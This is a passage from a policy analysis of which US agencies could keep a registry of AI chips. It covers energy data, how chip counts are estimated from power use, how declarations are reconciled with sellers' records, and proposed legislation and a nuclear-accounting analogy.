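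The third measure comes from the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3 (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). According to 商傳媒, the act requires the EIA to change Form EIA-861 so that its regular statistics include computing sites. The EIA uses this form to ask utilities each year about their customers, sales and revenue. The form is one of ten surveys that collect data from the companies that produce, deliver and sell electricity (EIA, 2025).

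A utility has little reason to hide a customer, though it doesn't know which chips the customer runs. The EIA also publishes much of the data from Form EIA-861 utility by utility, while individual answers to the new survey will stay secret. The revised form could therefore be more useful to investigators than the survey.

The act will also bring large data centers into FERC's cases more often. Orrick's *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026) reports that the act widens FERC's authority to approve transmission lines and protects other customers from the costs of serving "computational loads". These provisions concern power lines and bills, so Congress would have to add a separate duty before FERC could ask who owned the chips.

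### The survey that EIA had to destroy

In January 2024 the EIA decided it needed to know quickly how much electricity cryptocurrency miners were using. Miners run large halls of specialized computers that compete to process transactions and earn new coins. The agency estimated that they used between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of American electricity. Bitcoin's price had risen by about half in three months, which encouraged more mining, and the EIA worried about the strain on the grid in cold weather.

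The Energy Information Administration (EIA) asked the Office of Management and Budget for emergency clearance, which allows an agency to skip the usual public comments. The office agreed on January 26, and in early February the EIA began a mandatory survey of 82 cryptocurrency mining companies, planned to last six months. The form covered the mining machines, including their combined computing speed, as well as the power they used. In that respect, the survey was closer to a compute registry than anything the EIA has proposed since.

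The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and Riot Platforms, a mining company, sued in federal court in Waco, Texas, on February 22. They argued that the EIA had invented an emergency and that answering its questions would cost them money and expose business secrets. The next day Judge Alan Albright issued a temporary restraining order, finding that the plaintiffs could probably show that the EIA's reasons fell far short of what an emergency clearance requires.

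On March 1, about a month after the survey began, the two sides settled. The EIA agreed to end the survey, destroy the answers it had received, allow 60 days of comment on any replacement, and pay the plaintiffs $2,199.45 in costs.

The EIA failed on procedure, and the court never ruled that it lacked authority to question miners. The settlement left the agency free to ask again after hearing comments, and Form EIA-872 follows that slower route. The case is weak evidence that energy law cannot apply to large computing sites, but it does show that a general power to collect information gives little protection to an agency that rushes.

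Any federal registry holder, including BIS, faces the same risk, because the Paperwork Reduction Act also bars penalties for ignoring a form that lacks valid approval. An order to destroy records would do more damage to a registry than to a survey. The EIA can estimate a missing year of electricity use from other sources, but a registry holder that had to delete six months of transfers might never find out who had received the chips. Congress could avoid this by specifying the declarations in the registry law itself and exempting urgent ones from the paperwork rules.

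### Texas makes its own list

In 2023 the Texas legislature passed a law requiring large mining sites on the state's main grid to register with the Public Utility Commission of Texas. In November 2024, nine months after the court stopped the EIA's survey, the commission adopted the rule that put the law into effect.

The rule applies to sites that use more than 75 megawatts and can interrupt part of their demand. Site operators must state where the site is, who owns it and how much electricity it needs, and they must renew the registration every year. Existing sites had until February 1, 2025 to register. New sites must register within one working day of connecting to the grid, and a company that fails to do so can be fined up to $25,000 a day. The commission shares the information with the grid operator, which needs to know which loads can switch off when power is short.

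Texas is friendly to cryptocurrency miners, and Riot Platforms runs large mines there, yet the state made registration compulsory. Before any site had to register, the legislature had specified which sites were covered, what information they had to provide and which agency would collect it. The commission then wrote its rule in public and set penalties under an existing law. A compute registry based on a similarly specific statute would be much harder to stop in court than one based on a general power to gather energy data or survey defense industries.

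The register also shows that a narrow definition can miss AI hardware. It covers machines that add transactions to a digital currency's ledger, and several mining companies are moving into AI. In November 2025 the miner IREN agreed to provide Microsoft with Nvidia chips at its site in Childress, Texas, under a contract worth $9.7 billion. Computers that train AI models at such a site do not count as mining equipment, however much electricity they use. Unless another rule covers it, a mine that switches to AI can leave the register just as its hardware becomes relevant to a compute registry.

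### Confidentiality that binds investigators

The EIA plans to collect Form EIA-872 under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, Voltgrid News reports. The EIA would publish only aggregate figures. The law forbids using a company's identifiable answers for anything but statistics without the company's consent, and it expressly rules out using them for regulation or law enforcement. An official who knowingly discloses such an answer can go to prison for up to five years.

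If a data center reported 40 megawatts of computing equipment to the EIA but declared only 5,000 H100s to a registry at BIS, the EIA could not alert BIS to the discrepancy.

Information can flow more freely from BIS to the EIA than the other way. BIS could send the EIA its list of registered sites, and the EIA's statisticians could compare it with their own and report that the registry seemed to cover, say, 94 percent of the country's data center capacity. That would measure how complete the registry was without identifying anyone. But BIS would still have to find the other 6 percent itself, and in a state with only two or three large sites, even a total could identify a company.

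The EIA does not have to make this promise. Several of its forms for the power industry warn that the government may use the answers for regulation and law enforcement. It could collect chip declarations on the same terms, backed by the 1974 act's penalties of more than $10,000 a day. At that rate, a company's fines would take several years to reach $32 million, the cost of 1,024 new H100s.

The greater harm might be to the EIA's other work. A data center manager who filled in a confidential energy survey for the EIA in March and an enforceable chip declaration in April might not trust the agency to keep the two separate. Companies could start answering its surveys as guardedly as they would answer a regulator. Congress could separate the two offices by law, but it would then have created an enforcement body inside a statistics agency, with little benefit from putting it there.

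### Turbines in Memphis

Utility records don't include behind-the-meter power, which is electricity generated on a customer's own site. The best-known example is Colossus, a cluster that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI announced the project in June 2024 and had about 100,000 H100 chips running by September. The city's utility could supply only 8 megawatts at first and 50 from August.

By the rule of thumb of 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips, xAI's cluster needed around 100 megawatts. The utility supplied no more than half of that, and gas turbines on trailers supplied the rest. An official who relied on the utility's meter might have concluded that xAI had exaggerated the number of chips it announced.

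The chips were also already running when the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that generates the region's power, approved 150 megawatts for the site in November 2024, a reversal of the usual order. That supply did not arrive until the spring of 2025. Neither FERC nor Tennessee's utility commission sets the authority's rates or those of the city utility, so even the grid supply was outside the remit of the two regulators that would have handled it in many other places.

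The turbines did appear in other sources. In January 2025 xAI applied to the county health department for permits to run 15 of them. In April the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial photographs of 35, with a combined capacity of about 421 megawatts. In July the county permitted 15 turbines, totaling 247 megawatts. Air pollution permits seem to be a useful extra source for a registry holder, but they can be incomplete, since the photographs showed more than twice as many turbines as xAI had applied to run.

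xAI has drawn power for a second Memphis site from turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. A registry holder who checked the site only against power plants in Tennessee would again undercount its power supply.

Memphis is an extreme case, but the practice is spreading. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that delays in connecting to the grid have led developers to plan their own gas plants. If all the gas plants announced alongside American data centers were built and used, their emissions would equal 10 percent of the US power sector's 2025 emissions.

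This trend weakens the case for PJM's registry and the revised Form EIA-861 more than the case for Form EIA-872. The first two depend on what utilities know about their customers. The new survey goes to the data center, and the pilots asked about energy sources, so an honest operator would report its turbines. The EIA could compare that answer with a separate form it requires from owners of grid-connected power plants of 1 megawatt or more. An operator that stays off the grid and ignores the survey would appear on neither form.

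### Many tenants and one meter

Even a perfect reading of a site's power use does not show whose chips are using it. Landlords often rent one data hall to several companies, and the utility bills the landlord. If a building draws 30 megawatts and has six tenants, the energy records may name only the landlord, which may be a company created just to own the building. The Texas law partly solves this problem by requiring the name of the mine's owner, and a registry could similarly require a list of tenants.

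Power use also gives little information about the type of chip. Ten megawatts could run 10,000 H100s, a smaller number of newer and faster chips, or a bank's ordinary servers. If an owner replaced the H100s with chips that did three times as much work on the same electricity, the site's computing capacity would triple. The EIA would see no change in electricity use, and a registry holder relying on that data would miss the upgrade.

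When thousands of chips train one model, they tend to calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's demand can swing by many megawatts within seconds. Demand is smoother when a site runs finished models for many customers. NERC and the grid operators care about the swings because they can damage equipment. An engineer with second-by-second data might be able to tell that a site was training a model, but batteries and software can smooth out the swings, and the yearly totals that the EIA plans to collect would not show them at all.

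Energy records do not show when chips are sold within a building. The hypothetical buyer could sell its 1,024 H100s to another tenant on the same floor without changing the building's electricity use. If the new owner shipped them to Malaysia and installed older chips in their place, the meter readings might still look normal. Energy records can help the registry holder check a site, but they cannot establish the chain of custody needed to trace an export violation.

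### Who can remove a commissioner

On paper, FERC is more independent than BIS or the safety institute. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law allows the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A minister who wanted a cluster left out of the registry would have to persuade a majority of the commissioners, and any who objected could publish a dissent. FERC also recovers its costs through charges on the companies it regulates, although Congress sets the amount it can spend.

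A legislature can no longer assume that the protection against removal will shield the people who keep a registry. The Supreme Court upheld a similar rule for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935. In 2025 it allowed President Trump to keep dismissed members of several independent agencies out of office while their lawsuits continued, and that December it heard arguments on whether to overrule the 1935 decision.

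FERC has already come under political pressure. In February 2025 an executive order required independent agencies to submit important rules to the White House for review. In April Willie Phillips, a Democratic commissioner, resigned, reportedly after the White House asked him to. In October Energy Secretary Chris Wright used a power in the Energy Department's founding law to send FERC a proposal on connecting loads above 20 megawatts. He set a deadline for FERC to act, though FERC kept the final decision.

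A five-member commission still has an advantage over BIS, even if the president can dismiss its members. FERC votes on formal orders and gives reasons that a court can review, so a decision to exempt a company would leave a record. But if staff changed individual entries in a confidential database without a vote, the commission's structure would offer little protection, and outside auditors would matter as much as they would at BIS.

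The EIA has a narrower kind of independence that suits record-keeping. EIA notes in its release that, by law, no other government official has to approve its data, analysis or forecasts, so the energy secretary cannot lawfully demand a different total before publication. But the president can dismiss the EIA's administrator. In August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after a weak jobs report, and the next person to publish unwelcome figures will remember her dismissal.

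No president can fire NERC's chief executive, but utilities and other companies vote on its standards before NERC adopts them, and its money comes from charges that utilities pass on to their customers. This arrangement makes sense for technical rules that grid engineers have to carry out, but it would work poorly for a registry because the owners of large computing sites could end up voting on what they had to declare.

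State commissions vary too much to judge together. Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in some. Each commission could also define a cluster differently, and a company could move its chips to the state with the weakest rules.

### Auditors who have never counted chips

The energy bodies are good at comparing what different parties report about the same electricity. The EIA can check a utility's sales against its purchases and what its customers report, and FERC audits the books of companies that own transmission lines. NERC's regional partners inspect control rooms and cybersecurity records on site. This work is closer to reconciliation than anything the safety institute does. But the energy bodies usually track quantities rather than items with serial numbers, so a utility that loses some power in its wires every year doesn't have to trace each unit.

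Their capacity is another concern. The EIA lost more than 100 of its roughly 350 employees in 2025, before it took on an annual survey of 1,400 data centers. FERC has about 1,500 staff and can fine companies more than $1.5 million a day for each violation of the electricity laws. At that rate, a fine would exceed the price of the 1,024 new H100s in about three weeks. But FERC's staff specialize in power markets, pipelines and dams, and it cannot fine a company for a false statement about chips that is unrelated to electricity.

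FERC has had at least one serious lapse in protecting sensitive information. In 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported on an internal FERC analysis that found saboteurs could black out most of the country by disabling nine substations. The Energy Department's inspector general criticized the commission for failing to protect the material properly. A list of the country's largest AI clusters and their addresses would also tempt saboteurs.

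The energy officials who know most about large clusters work in the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Their engineers buy AI chips by the thousand and could quickly tell whether a site's declared equipment matched its power and cooling. The EIA or FERC could borrow them for difficult cases. But the department is offering companies federal land for AI data centers, so the engineers might have to check a project that the energy secretary had promoted.

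## One data center in three sets of records: a worked example

A hypothetical data center in Ohio can draw 100 megawatts. Its operator has filled it entirely with Nvidia B200 AI chips, all bought from the same American seller. The operator declares 40,000 chips but runs 44,000.

None of the three candidates would have either number on file today. BIS would probably have no record of the site, because the chips never left the United States. CAISI might know the operator as a model developer, but it has no reason to ask for a chip count. The energy bodies would know the most. The local utility would have to report the site to PJM, the regional grid operator, and the planned federal survey would collect the site's annual electricity use. In the pilots for that survey, EIA also asks about floor area and power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's total energy use to that of its computing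 equipment.

### From megawatts to chips

Anyone who knows a site's power can estimate its chips with a simple formula:

number of chips = facility power ÷ (overhead factor × power per chip).

The overhead factor covers cooling and losses in the power supply. Power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server's ordinary processors, memory and network equipment.

The B200 often comes in a rack called the GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 of them. Supermicro lists 132 kilowatts of power for its version of the rack, or 1.83 kilowatts per chip. For the overhead factor, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere, unless there is evidence for another value. With 1.2, the result is

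100,000 kW ÷ (1.2 × 1.83 kW) ≈ 45,000 chips.

The operator's 44,000 chips would therefore fit, drawing about 97 megawatts at full power.

Epoch AI's own version of the formula adds 14 percent for computing equipment outside the AI servers. That lowers the estimate to about 40,000 chips, the number the operator declared. An official who used this version would have no reason to doubt the declaration, even if the operator were running 44,000 chips at about 90 percent of full power on average.

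Published power figures differ even for the same rack. Nvidia says the rack draws about 120 kilowatts, which would allow 50,000 chips. At 132 kilowatts per rack and an overhead factor of 1.4, the site could hold only 39,000. The common rule of thumb of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s is even rougher. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts with cooling, and the Ohio site could run about 67,000 of them rather than the 100,000 the rule implies.

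### Why the meter may miss 4,000 chips

The 4,000 undeclared chips draw up to 8.8 megawatts, including cooling. That is only a tenth of what the declared chips use, so the operator could explain it in several ways. Either an overhead factor of 1.32 instead of 1.2 or racks that drew 145 kilowatts instead of 132 would account for all of it.

Utilization makes the yearly total even less informative. Suppose the site uses 675,000 megawatt-hours in a year, an average of 77 megawatts. That fits 40,000 chips running at 88 percent of full power, but it also fits 44,000 chips running at 80 percent. The estimate widens quickly as the official loses information:

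| What the official does not know | Assumed range | Chips that fit an average of 77 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: B200s, overhead 1.2, 80 percent of full power | None | 44,000 |
| Utilization | 70 to 100 percent of full power | 35,000 to 50,000 |
| Utilization and overhead | Overhead of 1.2 to 1.5 | 28,000 to 50,000 |
| Utilization, overhead and chip type | From the H100 to Nvidia's new Rubin | 16,000 to 73,000 |

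The overhead range matches the 99 data centers in Epoch AI's catalog, where total power is 20 to 50 percent higher than the computing equipment's power. Rack power also depends on the chip. Hashrate Index lists 190 to 230 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Rubin chips, well above the 132 kilowatts for a GB200 rack. Nvidia already has Rubin racks running at five cloud companies, so nobody can assume that a large site in late 2026 contains B200s.

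The highest reading of the year is not clearly more useful than the total. By the simple formula, the declared chips would draw at most 88 megawatts, so a reading of 95 would call for an explanation, but the operator could truthfully attribute it to storage servers or a hot afternoon. A low peak also proves little, because the power supplies in newer racks store energy to smooth out demand. Nvidia measured a 30 percent reduction in peak draw from the grid while the chips train a language model.

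Meters inside the building could do better. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that would measure the chips' power use so that a verifier could check whether the declared work adds up to the expected total. But they list predicting a workload's power draw as an unsolved problem, and the sensors would require access that a utility does not have.

### Ninety days of undeclared training

The missing chips could do a great deal in one reporting period. A B200 can perform about 5 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. If 4,000 of them work as one cluster at half their top speed, they carry out 10^19 operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

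10^19 × 7.8 × 10^6 = 7.8 × 10^25 operations.

The chips would pass the EU's training threshold of 10^25 operations in 12 days and the 10^26 threshold in the revoked American order in 116 days. Koopmanschap and Barten list four treaty proposals that would prohibit training above a fixed total, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The 4,000 chips would exceed the strictest limit in 28 hours but would take more than three years to exceed the loosest.

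At 30 percent of top speed, which might be more realistic for a team working in secret, the 90-day total would still be 4.7 × 10^25 operations. A discrepancy of a tenth, which can look like a rounding error in an energy survey, can therefore hide a training run that European law would treat as significant.

### The thresholds, in chips

The thresholds for reporting a data center or cluster correspond to very different numbers of chips. The EIA's planned survey starts at 1 megawatt of computing equipment, so the overhead factor doesn't apply. The 50-megawatt threshold in PJM's list and NERC's proposed standards refers to a customer's whole load, including cooling.

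| Threshold | H100s | B200s | Rubin chips at 230 kW per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW of computing equipment | 800 | 550 | 310 |
| 50 MW of total load, overhead 1.2 | 33,000 | 23,000 | 13,000 |

A threshold in megawatts therefore covers fewer chips with each more power-hungry generation, even though each chip does more work.

The revoked order set its threshold at 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second but did not say how many bits long the numbers had to be. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 and the newer GB300, a rack of 72 B300 chips, give very different counts depending on the number format. Most of the advertised speeds assume "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some zeros, but the figures here do not.

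| Number format | B200s needed for 10^20 | B300s needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit floating point | 10,000 | 6,700 |
| 8-bit floating point | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 16-bit floating point | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 8-bit integer | 20,000 | 600,000 |

The last row is correct. Nvidia drastically cut the B300's integer speed but kept its 8-bit floating-point speed. A rule that counted only 8-bit integer operations would exempt nearly every B300 cluster.

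Under a 16-bit rule, the Ohio operator's declaration of 40,000 chips is exactly at the reporting threshold. The operator could have claimed the site did not need to report by leaving out one more tray of four chips. An 8-bit rule would require a report even if the operator declared only half the chips.

The registry holder would have to set the counting rule by regulation, and CAISI could propose it. BIS's total processing performance (TPP) is a good starting point because it adjusts for the bit length of the numbers. The B200 scores 40,000 in 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit floating point. The B300 scores 60,000 in 4-bit and 40,000 in the other two, so the rule must also specify which score counts. BIS's export rules use the highest. FERC and the EIA have no comparable measure because counting megawatts has never required one.

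### Adding the seller's list

Suppose a new law makes the seller report domestic sales, and the seller's list shows 46,000 chips shipped to the Ohio site. The registry holder now has the shipment list, the operator's declaration and the site's power records.

The holder should check the units before subtracting anything. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200s, a tray contains four and a rack contains 72. Epoch AI notes that the industry uses these names loosely, so an invoice for 23,000 GB200s could cover 23,000 chips or 46,000. If the holder misread it, half the chips would seem to be missing.

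Once both records use the same units, the seller's list has 6,000 more chips than the declaration. The registry holder matches serial numbers and sorts the shipment into five groups.

| Chips on the seller's list | In the operator's declaration? | What the power records show | Cause it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Yes | Enough power for all of them | No discrepancy |
| 800 | No | No load, because nobody has plugged them in | Spares |
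| 1,152 | No | No load in Ohio, but perhaps a new load elsewhere | Resale |
| 48 | No | Too little to notice | Theft |
| 4,000 | No | Enough power for them if utilization is below 100 percent | Another tenant or a false declaration |

For its GB300 racks, Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays on site equal to 2 percent of the order, so that technicians can replace a failed tray by the next business day. For an order of 40,000 chips, that is 800 spares, which an inspector can find in a storeroom. The operator may have left them out because it thought only installed chips counted. The registry should still list them, since 800 chips would fill 11 racks.

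The 1,152 chips were in 16 complete racks that the operator sold to another company. If the buyer has declared the same serial numbers, the holder only has to correct the entries. If the invoice names a buyer in Malaysia and BIS has no license or report for the sale, the holder should refer the case to BIS.

Twelve trays holding 48 chips arrived at the loading dock and then disappeared. They would have added about 0.1 megawatts to the site's load, too little for their loss to show in any electricity record. The registry's holder would look for a police report and an insurance claim, and would mark the serial numbers as stolen in case someone tried to resell or register the chips.

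That leaves 4,000 chips. The operator's lease records may show that another company rents part of the hall. If that tenant owns the chips and has declared them, nobody has broken the law and the registry holder only needs to link the two entries. If the tenant owns them but hasn't declared them, the tenant is at fault. If there is no tenant, the operator most likely lied, although a clerk could have left out a row of racks by mistake.

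To settle the matter, an inspector has to choose chips on the data center floor and look up their serial numbers in the operator's declaration. Starting from the declaration would reveal nothing, because all 40,000 declared chips are there. Since one chip in 11 is undeclared, Baker's formula gives a sample of 25 for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. The undeclared chips probably fill about 56 whole racks, so the inspector should take one chip from each of 25 randomly chosen racks rather than 25 from one rack.

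Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately if they had access to the buildings. They would also install cameras to ensure that declared chips did not leave. Cameras would help detect the removal of the 48 stolen chips and the 16 resold racks, but the operator could keep the undeclared racks in a hall the inspectors never saw.

This reconciliation relies mainly on the seller's list, because that list is the only record outside the operator's control that identifies individual chips.

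### Chips without a seller

If the operator designs its own chips, as Google does, there is no sale and therefore no seller's list to reconcile with the other records. The power formula also becomes less reliable, because outsiders may not know how much power each chip uses. For servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74 to include the rest of the computing equipment. With that multiplier, the Ohio site could hold 48,000 chips of 1,000 watts each or 68,000 chips of 700 watts each.

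Real sites often mix chip generations. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data center in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of computing equipment and four types of Google chip, with a combined capacity of 199,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028, the power will rise by two thirds to 395 megawatts and the computing capacity will more than quadruple to 904,000 H100-equivalents.

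The best replacement for the seller's list is the manufacturer's delivery record. A holder could collect it from a few firms, since Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, dominates the advanced packaging of AI chips and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. But the manufacturer delivers to the designer, which distributes the chips among its sites. If the designer received 500,000 chips and its ten data centers declared 496,000 in total, the holder would know that 4,000 were missing but not where to look.

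The holder would have to ask for the company's internal transfer records and compare all ten sites at once. A chip on a truck between two of them would look missing until it arrived. If a chip seemed to be missing, it would be less likely than in the Ohio example that the company had resold it, and more likely that the company had moved it internally without recording the move.

### Turbines beside the building

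Now suppose the Ohio site gets 45 megawatts from the grid and up to 55 from its own gas turbines. As in Memphis, an official who relied on the utility's figure would think the operator had exaggerated its chip count, since 45 megawatts at 2.2 kilowatts per chip can power only about 20,000 chips. The grid supply would also be below PJM's threshold of 50 megawatts, so the utility might never report the site.

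Air pollution permits would reveal the turbines but could lead the official to overestimate the number of chips. The operator might install 80 megawatts of turbines to produce 55 reliably, so that some can be down for maintenance. Adding their full capacity to the grid supply gives 125 megawatts, or about 57,000 chips. To get closer to 44,000, the official would need the turbines' actual output.

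The mix of grid and gas power can also change while the chips stay the same. BloombergNEF reports that many developers intend to use their gas plants only until the grid connection is ready. When the Ohio utility supplies the full 100 megawatts, its records will show demand more than doubling. The registry holder should check whether the turbines have stopped before accusing anyone of hiding new chips.

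### How outsiders estimate data centers

Epoch AI faces the same problem but has no authority to demand information. It finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then looks for permits that describe generators or buildings. Its researchers estimate power by counting the cooling units and fans in the images. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment roughly indicates how much computing equipment is inside. They then infer the chip type from who owns the site and when it opened.

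The accuracy of these estimates can vary widely. At a building in Google's Omaha data center, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implied. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they at first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized as unrealistic for the size of the building.

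Using several sources helps. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building and settled on 147. Its analysis suggests that 80 percent of its estimates of computing power demand are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the Ohio site, that would mean an estimate between about 31,000 and 62,000 chips, even if Epoch AI had the chip type right, and that range is far too wide to reveal the 4,000 undeclared chips.

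Epoch AI's catalog covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 megawatts. Some large sites are hard to measure because Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of its own Trainium chips without obvious cooling fans outside. Even when Epoch AI has measured a site well, it often cannot tell which companies rent the chips or how many each uses.

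These estimates would still help a registry holder. If an operator declared 5,000 chips at the Ohio site, Epoch AI could tell from public sources that something was wrong. It could also alert the holder to a large undeclared site. But an operator who understood the method could put the 4,000 chips in a separate building. That building would draw 8.8 megawatts, just under the 10 megawatts below which satellite detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a classifier found every data center above that size and missed all four below it, though they caution that a single analysis does not establish a firm limit.

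The purchase would be harder to hide than the building. At Epoch AI's average costs, 4,000 B200s with their servers and networks would cost about $190 million. The seller would have records of the purchase, and a lender and an insurer probably would too.

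## Shared registries and new agencies

The registry holder needed the seller's list, lease records, power data and possibly BIS's license files to account for the 6,000 chips that the Ohio operator had received but not declared. No existing agency collects all of these. Several agencies could share the registry, or a government could create a new body to hold it. American lawmakers have proposed versions of both since 2024.

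### Five ways to divide the work

In the simplest arrangement, the law requires a lead agency to keep the registry and other agencies to send it the information they have. In a jointly run database, each agency uses common forms to collect declarations from the companies it already regulates, and one office maintains the records for all the agencies. The members of an interagency committee make decisions together but still work for their own departments. An independent commission has several members with fixed terms and its own staff. A new department can have the same powers as a commission, but it answers to a single cabinet secretary.

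| Arrangement | Who compels declarations | Who reconciles and corrects them | Who works with a treaty inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | The lead agency | The lead agency, using the others' records | The lead agency |
| Joint database | Each agency, from the companies it regulates | The office that runs the database | That office, on behalf of all |
| Interagency committee | Whichever members have the power | A secretariat, if there is one | The committee's chair |
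| Independent commission | The commission | Its own staff | The commission |
| New department | The secretary | The department's staff | The department, with the State Department |

A committee is better suited to making decisions than to keeping records. The usual model is the Treasury-chaired Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks. Each of its cases has a filing, a deadline and an outcome. A registry's work is continuous, because chips keep moving and someone has to investigate every small discrepancy. A committee would therefore need a permanent secretariat, and the agency that housed it would in practice become the lead agency.

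### The senators' four options

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of the most advanced AI models and the hardware that trains them. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) reproduces their text. Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware would have to report large purchases or uses to an "oversight entity" and know who their customers were, especially foreign ones. The senators suggested using the threshold from the 2023 executive order.

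They listed four possible oversight entities. An interagency body modeled on CFIUS could draw on specialists from several agencies and keep those agencies informed. The Commerce Department could use NIST and BIS. The Department of Energy had expertise in high-performance computing, oversaw the national laboratories and had long handled classified information. A new agency might make sense because the risks of frontier models did not fall neatly within any existing agency's jurisdiction.

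The senators wanted whichever body Congress chose to have AI scientists and engineers, along with experts on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, whom other agencies could lend. They did not mention auditors or inspectors. The framework was mainly about licensing models, and none of their four reasons concerned counting or tracing hardware, so those reasons do little to settle who should hold a registry.

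*Re* (2024), a letter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Romney's office, took no position on who the overseer should be. It asked for outside audits and an overseer with the authority to change computing thresholds quickly. It cited an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with an eighth as many operations. An overseer that had to ask Congress for each change would soon be using an outdated threshold.

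### An office in Commerce

Romney and the three other senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, chose Commerce in a bill they introduced in December 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there within 180 days. An under secretary with a national security background, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would have run it.

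The office would have combined a lead agency with some features of a committee. Eight agencies, including BIS, NIST, the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, would each have lent it at least one employee for at least a year. A BIS official could explain how smugglers disguise a buyer, and someone from Energy could judge whether a site's power fits its equipment. But borrowing an agency's staff would not have given the office access to that agency's files. The bill told the office to protect companies' sensitive information but did not specify which agencies could see it.

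Section 8 would have required the owner of any data center with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second to report the data center's location and the owner's name. The bill required nothing else, so the office would not have learned the number of chips, their serial numbers or who operated them. The Ohio operator could have filed a truthful report while running 4,000 chips that it had left out of every other record. Like the executive order, the bill did not specify a number format for the threshold.

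The bill would have required chip sellers and cloud providers to follow new standards for checking customers, but only foreign ones. They would have collected and kept each customer's name, internet address, ultimate owners and the place where the customer would use the product. They would also have reported customers or sales that might threaten national security, but the bill did not require them to send the office a list of ordinary sales.

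The hypothetical sale of 1,024 used H100s between two American companies would have required no customer check. A sale to a Chinese company's American subsidiary would not have required one either, because the bill counted any company organized under American law as a "United States person". The 2024 framework had asked sellers to report all large acquisitions. The senators narrowed this to foreign customers and so dropped the seller's list, which is the most useful record for finding undeclared chips.

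The penalties in section 9 were much stronger than the reporting duties. The under secretary would have had to fine anyone who broke the rules up to $1 million a day. At the maximum rate, fines would exceed the price of 1,024 new H100s in about a month. The attorney general could also have gone to court to enforce the act. Prison sentences of up to 10 years applied only to people who knowingly released a model that the under secretary had prohibited. The bill gave the office no right to enter a data center and count the chips.

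According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan, the new office was to prioritize national security "while ensuring the U.S. domestic AI industry remains dominant". The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar pair of tasks before 1975. The new under secretary and the head of BIS would both have reported to the commerce secretary, and the president could have dismissed either, so the people keeping the records would have been no more independent than those at BIS. Commerce would also have had to build the office and wait up to a year for its rules.

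The bill expired when that Congress ended, about two weeks after its introduction. Romney, who was retiring, had described it as a starting point for the next Congress and the incoming administration.

### Two agencies and one nuclear ledger

Two US agencies already share a national inventory of nuclear materials. The Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS) tracks uranium, plutonium and certain other materials, with records going back to the 1940s. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy, manages the system, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) co-sponsors it, according to NNSA.

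The organizations that hold the material file the reports, Energy Department sites under the department's orders and commercial companies under the NRC's regulations. Both use joint forms, including one for each transfer, one for changes in the total and one for the physical inventory. But Rubenstone, Tabatabai and Hembree note in *Management of Accountable Nuclear Material* that the department tracks some materials, such as tritium and neptunium, that NRC license holders do not have to report. A chip registry could work the same way, with BIS requiring more from exporters than another agency required from domestic buyers, as long as both agencies used the same identifiers.

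Software checks each submission for formatting and coding errors, and the system's analysts then review it by hand before accepting it. They contact the site about any discrepancy and periodically compare its books with its physical inventory. The same office prepares the American reports to the IAEA, including a monthly account of imports and exports. The IAEA therefore has one source for the figures, even though two agencies regulate the companies.

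NMMSS processes more than half a million records a year. A chip registry could easily exceed that, since a dozen sites the size of the Ohio data center would be enough if each chip had its own record. Rubenstone and colleagues also describe problems one could expect in a registry this old. Experienced accountants are retiring, nobody has rebuilt the software platform for some time, and some sites still submit electronic copies of paper forms that analysts may have to retype.

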